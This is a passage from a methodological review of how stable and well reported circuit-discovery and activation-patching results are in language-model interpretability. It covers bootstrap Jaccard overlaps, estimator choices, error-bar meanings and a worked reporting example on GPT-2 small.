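They varied the data by drawing 100 bootstrap resamples of the original prompts, by generating new datasets from the same source, and by paraphrasing the prompts. After each change, they searched for the circuit again, then averaged the Jaccard index over pairs of circuits.

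| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
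| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The three averages don't cover the same tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five rows that all three tests share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to the data sample, and that a circuit found on one dataset may be an artefact of that dataset. The bootstrap figures show that their whole procedure gives unstable lists of components, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the effects themselves are unstable. Several features of the results suggest other causes for the unstable lists.

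### Why the bootstrap looks worse than fresh data

For effects averaged over prompts, bootstrap resamples and fresh datasets of the same size should give about the same overlap. The difference between two bootstrap averages has variance $2s^2/n$, the difference between two averages from fresh samples has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, and $s^2$ estimates $\sigma^2$. A drop from 0.75 to 0.43 therefore needs another explanation.

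The bootstrap test and the test on fresh datasets probably sampled different populations of prompts, since Méloux and colleagues used both an existing IOI dataset and a separate prompt generator. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions) averaged 66% in the bootstrap test and 15% on fresh datasets. Redrawing the same prompts can't explain such a gap.

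On greater-than, the errors are much closer (21% and 24% for Llama-3.2-1B), but the overlap still differs. This could happen if the generated datasets are larger, since their averages would be more precise. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that resampling old prompts changes a circuit more than using new ones does.

### How much the variation between prompts explains

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much each edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was near 0.5 with exact patching and often exceeded 1 with gradient approximations. It was higher for the approximations because they reduced the mean more than the standard deviation.

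Even with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the average effect over 100 prompts is precise, with a standard error of only 5% of the mean. To see how this error affects the list, suppose an edge's effect is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the 20th edge has half the effect of the 10th. Neighbouring edges near rank $k$ then differ by about $1/k$ of their effect. By the formula above, the share of the list that changes is 0.56 times the relative standard error, or 2.8% for 100 prompts. The second column of the table gives the resulting Jaccard index, and the third gives the index assuming that effects are four times as crowded around the cut-off.

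| Coefficient of variation | Effects fall as 1/rank | Four times as crowded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

These figures are illustrative and assume 100 prompts with independent errors. In this model, variation as large as that of the exact effects doesn't bring the index down to 0.43, even when many edges have very similar scores. Gradient scores with a coefficient of 1.5 come close if many edges have similar scores. Those gradient scores would need nine times as many prompts to match the precision of exact patching.

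### Very small circuits

The selection rule probably accounts for much of the remaining instability. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges that a greedy search selects by absolute score. If these contain no path from input to output, they add edges until there is one, up to a limit of 2,000. Their rule requires only a path, whereas Hanna and colleagues, who designed the search, ran each circuit to measure how well it reproduced the full model's performance, and raised the number of edges when no circuit was faithful.

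The results include seven-edge circuits for IOI in both Llama models. Two lists of seven edges have an index of 0.75 if they share six edges and 0.40 if they share four, so a few swaps can lower the index a lot when lists are this small. These circuits also disagree with the full model on about two thirds of the bootstrapped prompts, so they are very unlikely to contain all the edges that matter for the task.

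For agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuit is a single edge. The index between two one-edge lists can only be 0 or 1, and the search found the same edge every time, so the table shows perfect scores. Without this row, the bootstrap average falls from 0.561 to 0.50. The circuit's reported KL divergence from the full model is exactly 0, yet the two give different predictions on 8% of prompts, which is odd because identical output distributions would give identical predictions.

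Requiring connected paths can also magnify a small error. If one edge in a four-edge path falls just below the cut-off, the search may discard the other three because they no longer form a complete path. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports a similar effect in image models. When a search selects among several similar components, small differences in the selection can "propagate and compound". Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in that study.

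A researcher can separate these causes without repeating the whole study. With the score of every edge on every prompt saved, they can bootstrap only the averages and keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges instead of pruning. If the resulting lists are stable, the pruning rule caused the instability. If the lists still vary, exact patching of the edges near the cut-off shows how much of the variation comes from the approximation.

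### Changing the estimator

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed how they estimated effects, how they combined effects over prompts, or which activations they patched in. They compared each result with the median circuit, their reference for that model and task. The table shows the most extreme cases, except for a comparison with the one-edge circuit. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the index and the two circuit sizes.

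| Model and task | Changed setting | Edges in reference and in new circuit | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IOI | Gradients at the two original prompts only | 7 and 448 | 7 | 0.016 |
| Llama, IOI | Blended activations | 7 and 117 | 5 | 0.042 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Blended activations | 20 and 5 | 1 | 0.042 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | Gradients at the two original prompts only | 6 and 9 | 1 | 0.071 |
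| Llama Instruct, greater-than | Median over prompts | 28 and 10 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Llama Instruct, greater-than | Blended activations | 28 and 17 | 4 | 0.098 |

In the first row, all seven reference edges appear in the larger circuit. The index is low only because the larger circuit has 64 times as many edges. The last four rows show real disagreements, since at most 30% of the shorter list appears on the longer one.

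Part of the disagreement about greater-than may arise because a sum over prompts counts an edge that matters on only a minority of them, while a median does not. Using more prompts would make each list of important edges more stable, but it would not make the lists agree.

### Different circuits that perform the same task

Lists can also differ because several different sets of components can each perform the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of edges that still perform a task when every other edge is set to zero. They penalised the search for reusing edges from earlier solutions. Two of the sets they found for IOI have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. With either set, the model scores the right name higher than the wrong one on every prompt. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges,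 roughly half as many.

The search gave varied results even without a penalty. Over 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the sets had 987 edges on average, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. That count somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because an edge that each run selects with 80% probability has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20.

The metric also affected how stable the list was. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI runs was 0.064 when the search optimised the answer alone and 0.340 when it minimised KL divergence from the full model. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the whole output distribution forces the search to keep edges that have little to do with the task, so a more stable list is not always more relevant to the task.

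These results bear mostly on claims that a circuit is unique. Many sets of edges can work, so a search for one need not converge as prompts are added. A ranking by exact component effect has one correct answer for a given metric and prompt population, apart from ties. But Chen and colleagues also found that lists from attribution patching changed when only the names in the IOI prompts changed. The overlap fell as the lists got longer, which is expected if lower-ranked components have more similar effects.

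### Reducing the variation

Wu and colleagues reduced resampling variation with the score they also used in their template experiment, which is based on a quantity called conductance. With $a_k$ for the activation and $g_k$ for the gradient at step $k$ of a $K$-step blend, it compares with the blended-prompt score as follows:

$$\text{blended-prompt score} = (a_K-a_0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

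Conductance and the blended-prompt score differ when an activation changes unevenly. In an example from a proof by Wu and colleagues, component A's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. A's true contribution to the output is 2/3, because the large middle step has no effect, and conductance gives this value. The blended-prompt score is the total rise times the average gradient, 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11. Component B's activation rises by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods correctly score it 1. The blended-prompt method therefore ranks A above B, although B contributes more.

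Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions. The output of a real model isn't such a sum, because later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so Wu and colleagues also tested conductance experimentally. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four subsets of 1,000, found a circuit for each, and averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B.

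Conductance was always at least as stable as the blended-prompt method for the same number of model runs, but it was not consistently better at reproducing the full model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect stability score by always choosing the same edges, and they rule this out by checking that the circuits still perform the tasks.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) use the bootstrap to select edges, a method they developed for a competition on finding circuits. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), some edges have positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. The method redraws the training prompts, recomputes the scores and discards edges whose scores don't have a consistent sign.

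This filter removes edges whose effects can't be distinguished from zero. It doesn't stabilize the selection of edges near the list's cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.50, an edge with an effect of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.02 has a positive score in every resample but makes the list in only half of them. The filter may also discard an edge that helps on one template and hurts on another, if the two effects nearly cancel. Nikankin and colleagues report more faithful circuits on several tasks and models, but they combined the filter with a preference for strongly positive edges and a new algorithm for assembling the circuit.

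### Paraphrases and templates

Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues for the finding that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but the averages suggest otherwise. Paraphrases had the highest mean overlap of the three tests, 0.799, and the lowest value for any model and task was 0.64. The October 2025 preprint already reported the mean. These results seem at first to conflict with those for the agreement templates in GPT-2 small, which formed two groups with almost no edges in common.

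The two studies tested different things. The near-disjoint groups appeared in subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. Their agreement prompts all have the form "The" plus a noun, so those prompts couldn't have shown a difference between sentence structures. A paraphrase can also leave the structure intact. Changing "went to the store" to "walked to the shop" keeps the order of the names and the final "to", and Franco and colleagues found that name order divided the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

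Averaging also affects the overlap between lists. Méloux and colleagues averaged each edge's score over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, while Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each prompt. Suppose one set of edges has an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and a second set has the reverse. Each edge then has an average effect of 0.5. A new dataset with the same mix of prompts gives the same list, so the overlap is high even though the model doesn't use all the listed edges on any single prompt.

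*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) falls between the two. Circuits for different variants of one task, each containing the top 5% of edges, had an average overlap between 0.30 and 0.66. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for two variants of a task about linking names to attributes had a Jaccard index of 0.46. On the second variant, its own circuit reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour, and the first variant's circuit reproduced 39%. On the first variant, the drop was smaller, from 108% with its own circuit to 96% with the second variant's. Both drops exceeded the noise floor estimated by bootstrap. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't show this asymmetry.

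*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares how much circuits overlap within and between bands of similar inputs in Pythia models. For attention components, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the overlap index differed by only 0.014 to 0.042. This difference was statistically significant in every model but far too small to support a claim that each band has its own circuit.

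### The proposed bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their components, or about 18 out of 20. A hundred resamples estimate how often a component makes the list to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error), and they take little compute when the per-prompt effects are already saved.

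A pass mark of 0.8 has serious weaknesses. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in the bootstrap test reaches it, the one-edge circuit for agreement in GPT-2 small. The threshold is easier to reach when the cut-off falls in a wide gap between effects, so a researcher could try several list lengths and report the one that passes. Long lists also overlap more by chance, so two random lists that each contain half of all components have an index of about 0.33. A list can also be perfectly stable for one template but wrong for the next, or stable only because the approximation makes the same error in every resample.

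The index also doesn't show which components are unstable. Suppose 15 heads make a list of 20 in every resample, and another 10 make it half the time. Two such lists share 17.5 heads on average and have an index of about 0.78, so the list fails. The index is almost the same, about 0.77, if 23 heads each make the list 87% of the time. But only the first result identifies any heads with near certainty, namely the 15 that make every list.

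Selection frequencies, the share of resamples in which each component makes the list, keep this information. Méloux and colleagues report them for 330 circuits in GPT-2 small, although these circuits differ in analysis settings as well as data. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 231 appeared in at least a tenth of them. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The paper reports seven edges above 80%, but its table of the most frequent edges shows only four. On either count, a few edges appear under almost any settings, while the presence of most others depends on the settings.

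A frequency still depends on the cut-off, since a component exactly at the threshold stays near 50% however many prompts the researcher adds. Weighted overlap avoids the cut-off by comparing the effects of all components directly. With $e_c$ and $e'_c$ for component $c$'s effects in the two samples,

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_c \min(|e_c|,|e'_c|)}{\sum_c \max(|e_c|,|e'_c|)}$$

where a component whose sign changes adds 0 to the numerator. In the earlier example of five heads whose effects differed by at most 0.04 between two templates, a threshold of 0.5 gave an ordinary index of 0.6. The weighted index is 0.98. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts every edge equally, whatever its score. The weighted version has its own limitation: if one prompt set doubles every effect, it falls to 0.5 although the ranking hasn't changed. Dividing each set of effects by its total first removes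 this problem.

How stable a list needs to be depends on its use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used the features in a circuit to build vectors, then added these to the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to reduce unwanted behaviour. When the researchers redrew the examples, the edges for sycophancy overlapped by only 0.58, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and the reduction in sycophancy hardly changed. These figures are rough because they come from only two resamples. The vectors average over many features, so they depend little on exactly which edges are on the list. A claim that one particular head performs a step of the computation is more sensitive to changes in the list because it involves no such averaging.

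## Reporting an effect estimate and judging a published one

Readers can check for the problems described so far only if researchers explain how they got their numbers. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers usually report a patching effect as a single number. Asiaee proposes defining the effect as the average of a score over a set of inputs and a set of interventions, stating all three, and reporting an interval with the estimate.

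### What six studies report

The tables below compare three earlier studies with three from 2026. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues introduced the noise-based method for tracing factual recall. The details given here for that study come from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which repeats the experiment on GPT-J. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for heads that carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. In *Grokking* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained 48-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 to study grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a model has learned its training examples.

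| Study | Metric | Prompts | Format | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Logit difference | "Many random samples" | 15 templates | Three unrelated names |
| Meng and colleagues, repeated on GPT-J | Probability | 501 facts | Factual statements | Noise on the subject |
| Todd and colleagues | Probability | No count given with the method | One main format | Shuffled answers in the examples |
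| Xu and colleagues | Log-probability | About 1,480 test words | One format, five sets of examples | Wrong descriptions, wrong answers or another question |
| Zhang and colleagues | Logit difference | A fixed set, size not given | One format | Another arithmetic problem |
| Yao and colleagues | Log-probability difference | 400 pairs to search, 192 to evaluate | One template for the search | Singular and plural swapped |

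An exact sample size in a paper may apply to a measurement other than the component effects. Wang and colleagues averaged the model's logit difference over 100,000 sentences and calculated one correlation from 500. But their main text describes the sample for the head effects only as "many random samples", so readers can't calculate a standard error for those effects.

Xu and colleagues report results for each of their three corruptions separately. When they corrupted the examples in the prompt, the significant heads in Llama-3.1 70B were in layers 17 to 40. When they corrupted the question instead, they found a later set of heads, including some in the last two layers. Averaging over the three corruptions would have obscured this difference.

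| Study | Error bar | Selection from many components | Check on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Standard deviation of attention weights | Largest effects | Sentences that repeat both names |
| Meng and colleagues, repeated on GPT-J | None on the map of average effects | No correction | Second model, same method |
| Todd and colleagues | Standard deviation of accuracy over five seeds | Ten largest effects in GPT-J | 20 other formats and ordinary sentences |
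| Xu and colleagues | 95% bootstrap interval over five runs | Sign-flip permutation test | Four other tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Standard deviation over five training runs and a set of problems | Comparison with random heads | 1,000 problems in the same format |
| Yao and colleagues | Standard error over three seeds of a search method | Ranking, then evaluation on new pairs | Other templates and Wikipedia |

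Only Xu and colleagues correct for the number of heads they tested. A head selected because its effect was the biggest of 384 should be compared with how large the biggest of 384 effects would be by chance. The random heads that Zhang and colleagues patched show only how large an arbitrary head's effect is. Yao and colleagues avoid the upward bias from selection by evaluating their circuit on pairs they didn't use in the search.

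The checks on other prompts test different things. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the recipient a second time, the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the giver a third time instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence didn't by itself cause the errors. This supports their account of how the model uses repetition, but it isn't a new estimate of any head's effect. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a whole circuit on 1,000 sampled problems, which had other numbers but the same format.

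### What different error bars mean

An error bar shows how much a result varies when something changes, so its meaning depends on what the researchers varied.

| What varies | Question the error bar answers |
|---|---|
| Prompts from the same templates | Would other names, places or objects give the same effect? |
| Templates | Would other wordings give the same effect? |
| Training runs | Would another model trained in the same way show the same effect? |
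| Random seeds of the analysis | Would repeating the analysis on this model give the same number? |

Yao and colleagues give an example of the last kind. Within head 13.7 of Pythia-1b, they searched for a single direction that carries the signal for whether the subject is singular or plural. Across three random seeds, they report an average sufficiency of 71.49%, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. The three searches therefore found directions that work almost equally well, but this standard error doesn't show how precise the estimate is for new sentences. If sufficiency varied between sentence pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 192 pairs would be 1.4 points, about 70 times as large.

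They also studied ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m. In every run, a small set of heads carried the agreement signal. This supports a claim about how such models tend to handle agreement, whereas the claim about head 13.7 concerns one trained model. They plotted the runs separately and found two unusual ones, in which the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply at the points where the training loss spiked. An average over the ten runs could have hidden this.

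Zhang and colleagues report that the effects of their top five heads had standard deviations below 0.05 across five training runs. The runs started from different weights but used the same training and test problems, so the spread doesn't include variation from changes in the training data. The researchers also say that the same heads "or their architectural equivalents" recur, but they don't explain how they matched heads between runs. A head's number isn't enough to match it, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves a model's output unchanged. If they matched heads by rank, the small spread shows only that the largest effects were similar in size across runs.

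Todd and colleagues report standard deviations over five random seeds, but their results show that these can be a poor guide to performance in other prompt formats. They summed the average outputs of the selected heads to form a "function vector", then added it to GPT-J's activations on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. Accuracy was 90.8 ± 0.9% in the original format and averaged 76.2 ± 13.8% across 20 others, a drop of about 16 times the original standard deviation. They don't specify in the text whether the 13.8 covers variation across formats, seeds or both. Formats are probably the main source, because the standard deviation was only about 1 point in the original format, with or without the vector.

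Xu and colleagues report intervals that show how much accuracy varies with the choice of examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 74.6 ± 4.7% with one example and 88.0 ± 0.3% with 24, so the choice mattered much more when there were few examples. All these prompts put an arrow between the description and the word, so the narrow interval for 24 examples doesn't cover other formats. Wang and colleagues' error bars show how much the name movers' attention varies between prompts.

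A conference checklist reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) covers much of this. According to the checklist, authors should name the source of variation behind each error bar, explain how they calculated the bar, and say whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

An ordinary 95% interval also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Suppose a head has no effect, and a researcher checks the interval after each of ten equal batches of prompts and stops as soon as it excludes zero. The chance of a false positive is then about 19% instead of 5%. Asiaee proposes intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. They require a score with fixed upper and lower limits, which logit difference doesn't have.

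### A worked report

All the numbers in this example are invented. In a search over GPT-2 small's 144 heads, a researcher finds that one head, here called H, has a large effect on the IOI task. To avoid the bias from selecting it, the researcher measures H again on 200 new prompts from each of three templates:

1. Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bag to
2. After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bag to
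3. John met Mary at the store. John gave a bag to

The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary". The researcher patches H's clean output into the corrupted run at every position and records the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher excludes no prompts. On every template, this difference averages 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 6.

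| Template | Patched run | Effect | Share of total effect | 95% interval over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 2 | −1.32 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| 3 | −2.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

The intervals assume that the normalised effect has a standard deviation of 0.15 within each template, which gives a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.011. The model performs the task equally well on all three templates, so H's small effect on the third doesn't mean that the behaviour is missing there.

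The pooled mean is 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.22 if the researcher treats the 600 prompts as independent. That interval would be reasonable for an even mixture of these three templates, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a fourth.

For a claim about templates in general, the data are the three template averages, as in the earlier treatment of clustered prompts. Their standard deviation is 0.156. With only three values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96:

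$$0.20 \;\pm\; 4.30\times\frac{0.156}{\sqrt{3}} \;=\; -0.19 \text{ to } 0.59$$

This interval includes both zero and values above half of the total effect. The data therefore support a claim about templates 1 and 2, where the effect is clear, but not one about IOI in general.

If the spread between templates stayed the same, testing 12 templates instead of three would narrow the interval to about ±0.10. The researcher should also use the new templates to test whether H depends on the word "and" between the names. Only template 3 lacks it, but that template also differs from the other two in other ways, so the researcher needs several new templates with "and" and several without it.

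Next, the researcher checks the probability of "Mary". In the corrupted run, "John" has a probability of 0.60, "Mary" 0.03 and all other tokens 0.37. For simplicity, the next table treats each template as one typical prompt. It gives each name's logit relative to the average logit of the other tokens, whose probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another.

| Template | Change in "Mary" logit | Change in "John" logit | Change in logit difference | Change in probability of "Mary" |
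|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.50 | −0.30 | +1.80 | +0.112 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −2.68 | +1.68 | −0.004 |
| 3 | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.003 |

The two metrics disagree on template 2. H helps almost as much as on template 1 when measured by logit difference, but does slight harm when measured by probability. This is because the patch mainly raises the logit of "Mary" on template 1, but on template 2 it lowers the logits of both names, and lowers that of "John" more. The probability of "John" falls from 0.60 to 0.10, and almost all of the lost probability goes to words other than the two names.

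H might carry a signal against the giver's name, or the patch might disrupt the model's prediction of names and so shrink the gap between their logits. To find out which, the researcher changes the second name to "Alice" instead, so that disruption alone should leave the logit difference near zero. If the difference rises from 0.1 to 1.5, H's output does help the model choose between the names on template 2, even though it doesn't make the right answer more likely.

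### Wording the claim

The researcher could describe the same results in several ways. An overstated version would be:

> Head H identifies the indirect object and accounts for 20% of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI (95% interval 18% to 22%, 600 prompts).

The average doesn't describe H's effect on any of the three templates, and the interval doesn't cover other templates. "Identifies the indirect object" describes a function that the patching experiment didn't test. "Accounts for 20%" suggests that the shares of different heads add up to 100%, but they don't have to, because heads interact.

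An empty version would be:

> Head H may play a role in IOI in some contexts.

This is true of almost any head, and no experiment could realistically contradict it. It also leaves out the strongest result, the clear effect on two templates.

A correct version would be:

> In GPT-2 small, we changed the second name in IOI prompts and then restored head H's original output. Restoring it recovered 0.30 of the total effect on logit difference on template 1 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.32), 0.28 on template 2 (0.26 to 0.30) and 0.02 on template 3 (0.00 to 0.04), with 200 prompts per template. On template 1, H mainly raised the logit of the recipient's name. On template 2, it lowered the giver's logit more than the recipient's, but it lowered both, and the right answer did not become more likely. We selected H from 144 heads using separate prompts. Three templates are too few to estimate its effect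 on IOI in general.

Another researcher could test this version by drawing new names and objects for the same three templates. If they measured an effect of 0.10 on template 1, the claim would be wrong.

### Questions to ask about a published effect

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines for interpretability research. It lists the choice of corrupted prompt as a pitfall of activation patching and recommends using several prompt distributions. The questions below cover that choice and the other main sources of error.

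| Question | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers restore a clean activation or corrupt one? | Concluding that the model needs a component when the test showed only that restoring it helps |
| What was the metric's value before the patch? | Missing a negative component because the answer's probability was already near zero |
| Did the right answer's own logit rise? | Mistaking damage, or a drop in the wrong answer, for support for the right one |
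| What differs between the clean and corrupted prompts? | Dismissing a head that computes the same thing on both |
| What is the effect on each template? | Relying on an average that describes none of them |
| Which prompts did the researchers leave out? | Applying an effect to prompts where the model fails |
| Did they divide by the total effect before or after averaging? | Letting one prompt with a tiny total effect dominate the result |
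| What varies in the error bar? | Treating a repeatable analysis as evidence about new prompts or models |
| How many components did they test, and did they measure the selected ones again? | Reporting a chance result or an inflated effect |
| Did they decide on the number of prompts in advance? | Stopping as soon as the interval happened to exclude zero |
| How often does each component make the list when the prompts are redrawn? | Treating a component near the cut-off as a firm finding, even in a list that passes the proposed 0.8 bar |
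| Does the claim cover only the model, metric and prompts tested? | Presenting a result about a few sentence frames as a fact about a task |
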